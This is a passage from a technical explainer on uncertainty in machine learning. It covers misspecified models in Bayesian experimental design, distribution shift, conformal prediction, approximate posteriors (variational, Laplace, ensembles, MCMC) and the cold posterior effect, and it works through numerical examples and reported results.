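The term with (f̄ − f*)² is the *misspecification bias*, which no training data can change. The term with (f̂ − f̄)² is the *estimation bias*, which depends on the data the system has learned from. The cross term is positive when the two errors tend to point the same way, which increases the total, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

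One of the test problems is simple enough to work out by hand. The true relation is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus a little noise, the test inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and the model is a straight line. The best line is y = −1.67 + 2x, and its misspecification bias is 5.7.

If the system instead chooses inputs by expected information gain, it measures only at −4 and 4, because uncertainty about a straight line is always greatest at one end of the range. The real curve averages −15 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 4, and the line through those points is −7 + 2x. Its estimation bias is 28.4, which brings the total error to 34.1. The table compares the two ways of collecting 100 observations, with a noise variance of 0.1.

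| Training inputs | Typical fitted line | Average variance of the line, by the model's own account | Real squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | −1.67 + 2x | 0.0020 | 5.8 |
| Chosen by information gain | −7 + 2x | 0.0013 | 34.1 |

By the model's estimate, the chosen data are a third better, but they actually make the error about six times larger. More measurements at the ends would only make the system more certain of the wrong line. The sandwich correction would not help, because a line can pass exactly through the averages at two points, so the leftover errors look like pure noise and the collected data show no sign of a curve.

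Tang and colleagues propose two alternative scores. One multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that is higher for inputs resembling the test inputs. The other, R-IDeA, also favours inputs where the current fit disagrees with a second fit, which is trained to match the same data but differ from the first. They compare both scores with standard information gain and with drawing inputs at random from the test distribution.

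When the model was misspecified, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three test problems, which were estimating the curve, the location of two signal sources, and the concentration of a drug in the blood. On the curve, the score that rewarded only resemblance to the test inputs also had lower error than standard information gain and random choice. With a correct model, all the methods reached similar errors on the curve, although that score reached them faster than random choice. On the drug problem, the information-based methods reduced error faster than random choice, as experimental design theory predicts.

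These results support choosing more representative data, but they are weaker evidence for exploiting the cross term. On the curve, the cross term is zero for every straight line the system could learn, because the errors of the best line, multiplied by any other line, average to zero. R-IDeA's advantage there must come from a smaller estimation bias. Its rule for finding inputs where the two errors have the same sign also uses only the size of a disagreement. If the truth at some input is 0, the best available prediction is 1 and the current prediction is −10, the disagreement is large but the errors have opposite signs. This contradicts the paper's theorem, which treats a large enough disagreement as sufficient for the errors to have the same sign.

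R-IDeA is also sensitive to its settings, and with one choice for the drug problem it did worse than random selection. Its advantage on the curve shrank as misspecification became more severe. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), which has two of the same authors, reports that on two problems with corrupted observations, R-IDeA's predictive distributions were further from the real distribution than those of standard design.

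### Past records as the proxy

Many system designers use past records in place of the data-generating process instead of simulating future data. This avoids assuming a particular model but assumes that the future will resemble the records. That assumption can fail in several ways, each with a different remedy.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic model makes errors on 5 per cent of patients under 65 and 20 per cent of older patients. If 90 per cent of the recorded patients are under 65, the error rate in the records is 6.5 per cent. At a hospital where half the patients are older, the rate will be 12.5 per cent. An analyst can correct the estimate by weighting each record by its age group's share of patients at the new hospital divided by that group's share in the records, which gives younger patients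 a weight of 0.56 and older ones a weight of 5. The weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 records then carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the records contain no older patients, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

Covariate shift does the most harm when the model is also wrong. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, it made little difference to the final error when the model was correct. A correct model learns the same relation wherever its data come from, but the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

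The relation between input and outcome may change too. Suppose a component fails 2 per cent of the time until a new supplier takes over, and 5 per cent of the time afterwards. Pooling 10,000 old records with 500 new ones gives an estimate of 2.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.9 to 2.4. The old records make that interval narrow, but they also make it miss the current rate. Using only the 500 new records gives 5 per cent, give or take 1.9, which is much less precise but centred on the current rate. Reweighting by input cannot fix this change, because the same input now leads to a different outcome.

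Sometimes the recorded label is a *proxy label*, which stands in for the outcome of interest. The definition of sepsis behind some hospital alerts is a well-known example. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and clinicians record it for 60 per cent of those who have it and 2 per cent of those who don't. The recorded rate will be 7.8 per cent. A model trained on unlimited records can be perfectly calibrated to the label and still underestimate how common the condition is. If one ward records 80 per cent of its cases and another records 40 per cent, the model will predict lower risks for patients in the second ward even when the two wards are equally ill.

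More records make such a model more certain about which patients clinicians record as ill, which is not the same as who is ill. The remedy is to check the true outcome for a sample of patients. If this audit showed that clinicians record 60 per cent of ill patients and 2 per cent of the others as ill, and the records show illness in 7.8 per cent of all patients, the true rate would be (7.8 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 10 per cent. Audits are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another hospital.

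### Conformal prediction and its dependence on the records

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into intervals without assuming that the model is right. Suppose an analyst has a fitted model and 99 records that were not used to fit it. The analyst measures how far the model's prediction is from the outcome for each record. For a target coverage of 95%, the 95th smallest error becomes the margin, which the analyst adds to and subtracts from each new prediction. With n records and a target coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

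The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 records and the new case is equally probable. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being among the lowest 95. For the sensor, the margin would be about 3.9 instead of the model's 1.96. The interval for the next reading would have the right coverage even though the assumed variance is still wrong.

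The guarantee holds only on average, however, so coverage can still be poor for a particular group. In the hospital example, overall coverage of 95 per cent could consist of 97 per cent for younger patients and 77 per cent for older ones. At the new hospital, where half the patients are older, coverage would fall to 87 per cent. If the label is a proxy, the guarantee applies to the label and not to the patient's real condition.

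Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, put a limit on how much coverage such changes can cost. They allow the analyst to give each record a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, so that less relevant records count for less. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum over records of w̃_i × d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1).

Here d_i measures how much swapping record i with the new case changes the distribution of the list of errors. The measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds for any choice of weights.

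Suppose an analyst has 1,000 records, 900 of them from before a change of equipment. If d_i is 0.3 for the old records and zero for the new ones, weighting all records equally could lower coverage by up to 27 percentage points. Giving the old records zero weight removes this loss, but the margin is then computed from only 100 records and varies more from sample to sample.

The bound can be very loose. For the two hospitals, d_i is at most 0.4, so the bound guarantees only about 55 per cent coverage, while the actual coverage is 87 per cent. The distances are also unknown in practice. The result therefore explains why recent or similar records deserve more weight, but an analyst can rarely use it to work out how much coverage a particular system has lost.

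### Robust methods and what they cost

Statisticians have proposed several ways to make learning and data selection less dependent on a correct model. The table compares them on the sensor example, giving the approximate coverage of 95 per cent intervals after a very large number of readings when the real variance is 4 and when it is 1, the value the engineer assumed.

| Method | Mean (real variance 4) | Next reading (real variance 4) | Mean (real variance 1) | Next reading (real variance 1) |
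|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 67% | 67% | 95% | 95% |
| Sandwich covariance | 95% | 67% | 95% | 95% |
| Gibbs posterior, learning rate ¼ | 95% | 67% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| Prediction-oriented posterior | Nearly 100% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Model that also learns the variance | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The method in the last row is the best choice when someone knows what is wrong with the model, and the other methods are for cases where the problem is unknown.

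Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with a loss function chosen by the analyst. This gives a *Gibbs posterior*, proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(−ω × loss), where the learning rate ω controls how much weight the data get. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. In the sensor example, setting ω to ¼ gives a posterior variance of 4/n, which is correct if the readings' real variance is 4. If it is 1, the interval is twice as wide as it should be, as if the engineer had discarded three quarters of the readings.

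Barlas and colleagues extend this approach to choosing experiments. Their main version uses a loss that gives little weight to observations far from the current prediction. Their score for candidate experiments also gives less weight to imagined outcomes that look like contamination. They tested it with correct models, with corrupted observations and with the wrong noise distribution. The figures below are distances between the predicted and real distributions of outcomes, so lower is better.

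| Problem | Condition | Standard design and update | Standard design, Gibbs update | Gibbs design and update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Correct model | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Linear regression | Corrupted data | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.480 |
| Linear regression | Wrong noise | 0.162 | 0.131 | 0.113 |
| Drug concentration | Correct model | 0.111 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
| Drug concentration | Corrupted data | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.367 |
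| Drug concentration | Wrong noise | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.204 |

On the drug problem, robustness tripled the distance when the model was correct. The gain on linear regression with a correct model may reflect the test's prior, which was deliberately set far from the true coefficients. With corrupted data, most of the improvement came from the Gibbs update, and the new way of choosing experiments added less. The corrupted-data scores measure how well a method predicts clean data, which is the right test only if the corruption is a fault that users want to ignore.

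The method is slower, and its learning rate has to be chosen well before any data exist. On the drug problem, a run of five experiments took 432 seconds instead of 344. For locating two signal sources, where accurate updating takes a lot of computation, a run of 30 experiments took about 14 hours instead of 12. When Barlas and colleagues lowered the learning rate for linear regression from 1 to 0.4, the method performed worse than standard design.

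**Maximin design.** Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of experiment as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an adversary then picks the data-generating process that makes the design least informative, within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the experimenter's model. The solution replaces expected information gain with *Sibson's α-mutual information*, which measures information with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence at α = 1. As α falls towards 0, the adversary becomes more powerful and the estimated value of every experiment shrinks to nothing. For α close to 1,

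robust gain ≈ expected information gain − ((1 − α)/2) × variance of the information gained,

so the score penalises experiments whose payoff is erratic. The matching update raises the likelihood to the power α, which is the same as a Gibbs posterior with a learning rate of α.

They ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems in which the real data were more variable than the model assumed. Standard posteriors were severely overconfident, and coverage improved as α fell. The best robust designs reduced estimation error from 0.106 to 0.071 when comparing two product variants, but only from 0.257 to 0.247 in a linear regression.

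Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that the designs can be too conservative. At the smallest α in the regression, 0.056, about 18 observations count as one, so if the model were correct, intervals from a large sample would be roughly four times too wide. In a version of the comparison with 100 subjects, the robust score assigned every subject to one variant at five low values of α, so any conclusion about the other variant would have come entirely from the prior. The average error was higher than under the standard design at the smallest of these values (0.120 against 0.106) and lower at the other four, but few people running a comparison would accept this allocation.

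**Prediction-oriented posteriors.** Standard and Gibbs posteriors keep narrowing as data accumulate, even around a wrong model. White and colleagues instead study posteriors scored by how well their combined predictions fit the data. The standard method averages the log probability of the data over parameter settings. The prediction-oriented method averages the probability first and then takes the log, so a spread of settings can score better than any single one.

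For the sensor, the model assumes a variance of 1, but the real variance is 4. The posterior over the mean stops narrowing when its own variance is 3, because adding the assumed variance of 1 then gives exactly 4. If the real variance is 1, the posterior keeps narrowing. Its predictions have the right coverage in both cases, but when the real variance is 4, its spread no longer describes uncertainty about the mean. After 10,000 readings, the real uncertainty is about ±0.04, while the posterior's 95 per cent interval is ±3.4.

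White and colleagues tested the method on a polynomial and on a simulation of a contaminant moving through porous ground. The method described uncertainty better than the standard one, and on the contaminant problem it gave less biased parameter estimates when they also added a correction to the physics. It needs more computation because it estimates the joint probability of high-dimensional data. With a slow simulator, this requires many runs and further approximations.

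The most direct response to a model that cannot match reality is to add a flexible correction, called a discrepancy term, and learn it from data. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (Yang, Chen and Wu, 2025) adds a neural network to the equations of a physical model. In each round, the method chooses a measurement that is informative about the physical parameters, finds the parameter values that best explain the result, and then adjusts the network to reduce the remaining error. The paper reports that the method efficiently locates the source of a contaminant in a moving fluid, including when the correction has many parameters.

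The approach takes less computation because the network gets a single best setting instead of a posterior, but this means the system's uncertainty leaves out uncertainty about the correction. Choosing measurements for the physical parameters alone can also leave the correction unlearned. In the straight-line example, those measurements all lie at −4 and 4, where x² is always 16, so no correction fitted to them, however flexible, could distinguish a curve from a shift in the line's height. Yang and colleagues guard against this by separately estimating how informative each dataset would be about the correction, so that the system can avoid learning from uninformative or misleading measurements.

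## Replacing the exact posterior with an approximate one

Yang and colleagues add a learned correction to a physical model, using a single best estimate of the correction network's parameters instead of a posterior. Nearly every system with more than a few parameters needs a similar approximation. The common approximations can understate uncertainty for one question and overstate it for another, even within the same fit.

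### The normalising integral

The obstacle is the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, which divides by the total of prior times likelihood over all parameter settings. Statisticians call this total the *evidence*:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / evidence, where evidence = ∫ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) dθ.

For the coin that landed heads nine times and tails once, the evidence is the integral of θ⁹(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1/110. Where no formula exists, a computer can approximate the integral by adding up the product over a grid. With 100 grid values per parameter, that takes 100 evaluations for the coin, 10,000 for a model with two parameters and 10²⁰ for a model with ten. This makes the method impractical for modern neural networks, which can have millions of parameters.

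*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the product of the likelihood and the prior is usually easy to calculate for any one parameter setting. Without the evidence, an analyst can work out that one setting is three times as plausible as another, but not the probability of either. Predictions need another integral besides the one for the evidence, because they average the model's output over the whole posterior.

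### Factorised variational inference

*Variational inference* turns the first integral into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, and a computer searches the family for the member q that is closest to the posterior. In the *factorised* (or mean-field) version, q usually gives each parameter its own normal distribution, independent of the others. The search relies on an identity:

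log evidence = { average over q of the log likelihood − KL(q, prior) } + KL(q, posterior).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over q. The evidence does not depend on q, so raising the part in braces lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. That part involves only the prior, the likelihood and averages over q, so a computer can estimate it. It is higher for distributions that fit the data and lower for those far from the prior.

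For neural networks, the standard version learns a mean and a variance for every weight. This doubles the number of learnable parameters, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). To make a prediction, the system draws several sets of weights from q and averages their outputs.

The factorised fit loses every correlation between parameters. Suppose the exact posterior for two parameters is normal, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The inverse of its covariance matrix has 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26 in both diagonal positions. If q has variances s₁ and s₂, its divergence from the posterior is, apart from a constant,

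½ (5.26 s₁ + 5.26 s₂ − log s₁ − log s₂).

The minimum is at s₁ = s₂ = 1/5.26 = 0.19, which is the variance either parameter would have if we knew the value of the other.

Under the exact posterior, the sum of the two parameters has variance 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8, and their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2. The factorised fit gives both a variance of 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. Its 95 per cent interval for the sum therefore contains only 46 per cent of the exact posterior's probability, while its interval for the difference contains more than 99 per cent.

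The two errors are linked. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the ratio of the factorised variance to the exact variance always averages 1 over the posterior's principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the parameters. A factorised fit that is too narrow in some directions must therefore be too wide in others. Here the ratios are 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference.

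They also show that the factorised fit is too uncertain on new inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose a model predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise, both parameters have a prior variance of 1.9, and x₂ = −x₁ in every training example. The data don't constrain the sum of the parameters, so its variance stays at the prior value of 3.8. With enough examples, the variance of the difference falls from 3.8 to 0.2, which gives the posterior above. Predictions for inputs like the training data depend on the difference, and the factorised fit overstates its variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that the fit is too uncertain on such inputs, on average, for any linear regression with normal noise and the same prior variance for every parameter.

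In this example, the data do not reduce the variance of the sum, but the factorised calculation gives a reduction of 3.42, all of which is update error. A system that used the fit to choose its next measurement would treat the sum as almost known, although none of the measurements provided information about it. For the difference, the update error is only −0.18.

The inflation becomes severe in large models. Suppose every parameter has a prior variance of 1 and each input has the same value for every parameter, so the data inform only one direction. If there are enough data to cut the exact variance in that direction to 0.01, the factorised fit gives 0.02 for a model with two parameters and 0.91 for a model with 1,024, because it divides the information from the data among all the parameters. Odgers and colleagues prove that the fit's variance approaches the prior's as the number of parameters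 goes to infinity.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. KL(q, posterior) averages over q, so it becomes large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but regions that q leaves out have little effect on it. Minimising it tends to produce distributions that are too narrow. KL(posterior, q) averages over the posterior, so it becomes large when q leaves out a region that is plausible under the posterior, and minimising it tends to produce distributions that are too wide.

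For example, suppose a posterior has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1, and q must be a single normal distribution. If q covers only the peak at 5, KL(q, posterior) is 0.69, the logarithm of 2. If q covers both peaks, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, the divergence is about 3.7, because much of q's probability falls between and beyond the peaks, where the posterior has almost none. The reverse divergence, KL(posterior, q), is about 24 for the q on one peak, and the broad q minimizes it among single normal distributions.

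Neither direction restores a missing correlation:

| Quantity | Exact variance | Fit minimising KL(q, posterior) | Fit minimising KL(posterior, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parameter | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

The second fit gets each parameter right but makes the variance of their difference ten times too large. Practitioners mostly use the first fit because it requires averages only over q, which is easy to sample, whereas the second requires averages over the posterior they are trying to avoid computing.

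As Yao, Vehtari and colleagues observe in *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the search also does not show whether q is close to the posterior, because the quantity it maximises differs from the divergence by an unknown constant. Closeness has to be tested separately.

### Laplace, dropout and ensembles

Three other methods start from ordinary training and add uncertainty to its result.

**Laplace approximation.** Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds the most probable parameters. The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that peak, then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred there, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature. It ignores other peaks and any asymmetry. For the coin, the peak is at 0.9 and the curvature is 9/0.9² + 1/0.1² = 111, so the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.095. It puts 15 per cent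 of its probability on biases above 1, which are impossible.

If the posterior is normal, as with the two correlated parameters, the approximation is exact. But for large networks, engineers often keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In the two-parameter example, this gives 0.19 for each variance, the same incorrect value as factorised variational inference. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, show that Laplace estimates closely resemble the textbook variance formulas for a linear model built from the network's gradients. They use this link to derive a sandwich version for deep networks, which also allows for noise that differs between inputs.

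Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on, run the same input many times and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. This amounts to an approximate posterior in which the weights leaving each unit are either at their learned values or at zero. The designer usually sets the dropout rate, and the spread may have little to do with the amount of data. In a model that multiplies an input by a single weight, a dropout rate of 10 per cent always gives predictions a standard deviation of one third of their mean, whether the model has learned from ten examples or ten million.

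A deep ensemble averages networks trained separately from different random starting points. It can cover several peaks of the posterior, which Laplace and factorised fits cannot, but its spread comes from the randomness of training. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this training variability from data variability, the change in the fitted model that a different dataset would have caused. An ensemble trained on one dataset directly samples only training variability. In the two-parameter example, the posterior has a single peak, so every member would converge to the same values and the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

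Some newer methods push the ensemble members apart so that together they behave more like samples from the posterior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe two versions. The first separates the members' weights. The second separates their predictions instead, because networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

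### Sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* produces a sequence of parameter settings that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so it doesn't require choosing a simple family. In the basic algorithm, the computer proposes a new setting and divides the prior times likelihood there by the same product at the current setting. It accepts the move if this ratio is above 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. For the coin, a proposed move from a bias of 0.9 to 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5¹⁰/(0.9⁹ × 0.1) = 0.025, so the computer accepts it about one time in forty. The computer doesn't need the evidence, because it would cancel from the ratio.

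*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* proposes better moves by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior. Each simulated step requires a pass through the entire dataset, which is too slow for most neural networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reduces the computation by starting several chains from trained networks and using a newer sampler. It reports running up to ten times as fast as methods based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with equal or better predictions.

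Other samplers save time by estimating each step from a small random batch of data, but the noise in those estimates changes the distribution that the chain settles on. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured this bias by adding artificial noise when sampling from ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. They calculated the squared error in the average of each parameter's square, relative to that square's variance. On one distribution, this error was 0.0001 for a sampler with noise-free steps. For stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the simplest small-batch sampler, it was 0.033 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.189 when the noise was correlated across parameters. In the correlated case, a correction that rescales the noise reduced the error of their own small-batch sampler from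 0.502 to 0.055, still hundreds of times the noise-free figure.

### What the approximations miss in neural networks

Early work on approximate posteriors for neural networks focused on gaps between clusters of data. A model that has seen inputs near −1 and near 1 should be less certain about inputs near 0. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that two popular approximations, a factorised posterior and Monte Carlo dropout, can show little or none of this increase in uncertainty. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of standard rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin on a line through it, the variance under a factorised posterior at any point on that line closer to the origin than both is at most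 the sum of their variances. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at −1 and at 1, it cannot exceed about 0.14 between them. With Monte Carlo dropout, if the inputs themselves are not dropped, the variance between any two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

The restriction comes from treating the output weights as independent. For given first-layer weights, the output variance is then a sum of squared unit activations, each multiplied by a positive number. Every term curves upwards, so the sum cannot form a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would allow negative terms, which could produce a hump.

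Foong and colleagues then fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, while the factorised and dropout fits were as confident in the gap as near the data. The overconfidence therefore came from the approximations, not from the network or its prior. Networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous pattern of variance under both approximations, but training often failed to find the right one. According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a version of the Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights did far better than the factorised fit in such gaps.

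Nobody had a trustworthy reference for larger networks until Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. They compared cheaper methods with this reference on clean test images and on images corrupted with noise, blur and similar defects. The table shows how often each method's top choice matched the reference's, the average total variation distance between their probabilities, and accuracy.

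| Method | Same top choice (clean) | Distance from reference (clean) | Accuracy (clean) | Accuracy (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Small-batch sampler with momentum and cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
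| Factorised variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The first row compares one chain of the reference with the other two, so it measures how much the reference's own chains disagree. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor convergence in the predictions for most images, but some individual weights clearly had not converged. Even so, the ensemble was closer to the reference than factorised variational inference was, although many people regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

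Recent comparisons broadly agree on how the approximate methods rank. Cheng and colleagues tested variational, Laplace and ensemble-like methods on three image collections, with three random seeds per configuration. The two factorised variational methods were consistently the weakest, even at their best settings, while the ensemble-like methods often matched or beat ordinary training. The Laplace approximation ranked well on log loss but poorly on calibration.

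Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared the importance of the approximation with that of the formula used to summarise uncertainty. They tested a new score, which measures uncertainty separately for each disease grade, on 39,970 retinal photographs. Among the images the system did not refer to a doctor, the score reduced the risk of missing serious disease by 34.7 per cent relative to the BALD formula. But across their three tasks, they concluded that the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

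Even a better approximation would not capture every source of error. Paplhám and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known process. The usual methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their shared bias.

### Cold posteriors

If the model is right, the exact posterior should give the best predictions on average. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that neural networks often predict better when engineers deliberately sharpen the posterior. They raised it to a power,

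p_T(θ) ∝ [ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ]^(1/T),

where T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A temperature below 1 gives a *cold posterior*, which concentrates more tightly around the most probable settings. In their experiments, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinary network. Researchers have proposed four main explanations.

The first is *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image. The copies carry extra information that the likelihood does not count, so a sharper posterior may be appropriate. When Izmailov and colleagues turned augmentation off in the code of the 2020 study, the effect disappeared. With their own sampler on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. Augmentation can't fully explain the effect, though, because Cheng and colleagues used none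 and still found a pronounced effect with factorised methods. They also cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and colleagues, in which the effect persisted when the model treated augmentation in a principled way.

A second explanation is that the likelihood is misspecified. People who build image collections often discard ambiguous pictures. If they keep a picture only when three independent labellers agree, its label reflects three judgements, and a model that treats it as one judgement learns too little from it. This is a proxy error, since the model assumes noisier labels than the data-generating process produces.

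The prior is another possible cause. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that heavier-tailed priors could weaken the effect with small-batch samplers. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports better performance at lower temperatures for game-playing systems that learn by trial and error, and links this to misspecified priors. But Cheng and colleagues compared four common families of prior at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and found little difference between them with any of their methods. They tested only simple priors with fixed settings, so a more carefully designed prior could still matter.

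The fourth explanation is update error. For the linear models that Odgers and colleagues study, cooling leaves the mean of the factorised fit unchanged and multiplies all its variances by T. The fit is too wide for inputs like the training data, so cooling brings it closer to the exact posterior there, even when the prior and likelihood are correct. In the two-parameter example, a temperature of 0.53 corrects the variance of the difference, but correcting the variance of the sum takes a temperature of 10, so no single temperature corrects both. On real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones.

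The differences between methods support this explanation. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the effect was strong for factorised variational methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation and weak for the ensemble-like methods. A flaw in the data or the model should affect all of these methods, although not necessarily to the same degree.

The linear theory implies that factorised fits are less confident than the exact posterior on familiar inputs, but in the earlier reference study, Izmailov and colleagues found the factorised fit more confident than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on clean CIFAR-10 images. Unlike posteriors in linear regression, network posteriors contain many distinct solutions, and a fit that covers only one misses the disagreement between them. Update error probably explains part of the cold posterior effect in factorised methods, but the size and even the direction of that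 error can differ between networks.

### When a closer approximation predicts worse

On the corrupted images in the table, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the least accurate method, eight percentage points behind the simplest small-batch sampler. At high levels of corruption, a single ordinary network did better. Among the small-batch samplers, the one closer to the reference was also less robust.

A linear model suggests one possible reason. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image. The data then contain no information about its weight, so the exact posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets the weight to zero. If corruption lights up the pixel in a new image, the ordinary model's output doesn't change, but each sample from the exact posterior adds a random contribution. These contributions cancel on average in a linear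 model, but may not in a deep network, where they pass through nonlinear units. The exact posterior follows from a prior under which large weights on that pixel are plausible, and that prior may be a poor one for photographs.

Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior made its predictions much more robust to noisy inputs, whereas Odgers and colleagues recommend warming for unfamiliar inputs. But Odgers and colleagues wanted to match the exact posterior of a model they knew to be correct, while Izmailov and colleagues scored predictions against real labels, so errors in the model also affected the scores.

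An approximation can therefore do well because its update error offsets a proxy error, as the half-weight shortcut did for the coin. Suppose that, in the two-parameter example, the measurement noise has twice the variance the model assumes. For parameters drawn from the prior, the average squared error of the estimated difference is then 0.39 instead of 0.2. The factorised fit has an inflated variance of 0.38, so its intervals cover the true difference about 95 per cent of the time. The exact posterior still has a variance of 0.2, and its intervals have only 84 per cent coverage.

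Switching to exact computation without also correcting the assumed noise would therefore lower coverage by 11 points. The offset holds only for the difference. For the sum, which the data do not inform, the factorised intervals would still cover the truth only 46 per cent of the time, and exact computation would raise that to 95 per cent.

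## Predicting how a model will change when new data arrive

An approximate posterior describes a system's current beliefs. Estimating the value of new data also requires predicting how those beliefs will change when the data arrive. Engineers often assume one update method for this prediction and later use another, which creates a second form of update error.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) points out that much active learning scores each candidate example as if the model will learn from its label by Bayes' rule. Once the label is obtained, however, the example is added to the training set and the network is retrained by gradient descent. The score may therefore be accurate for a Bayesian update but not for the retraining that takes place.

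### Substitutes for retraining

Exact conditioning (updating by Bayes' rule) is easy for the coin but infeasible for most networks, so designers choose among updates that take less computation.

One option is to reweight an ensemble. When a label arrives, the system multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave to the label, then rescales the weights. With enough exact samples from the posterior this is Bayes' rule, but reweighting cannot add new networks to the ensemble. Suppose five members with biases of 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 represent the beliefs about the coin after nine heads in ten tosses, and the next 100 tosses give 50 heads. Nearly all the weight moves to the member with bias 0.7, so the ensemble predicts 0.70 with almost no uncertainty about the bias, while exact conditioning gives 0.54.

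Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, measured the mismatch on handwritten digits. They drew 10,000 samples from a dropout network, reweighted them using five new labelled images, and compared the result with a network retrained on the same images.

| Five new images | Change in accuracy, reweighting | Change in accuracy, retraining |
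|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7% | +2.0% |
| Chosen at random | 0.0% | +1.8% |

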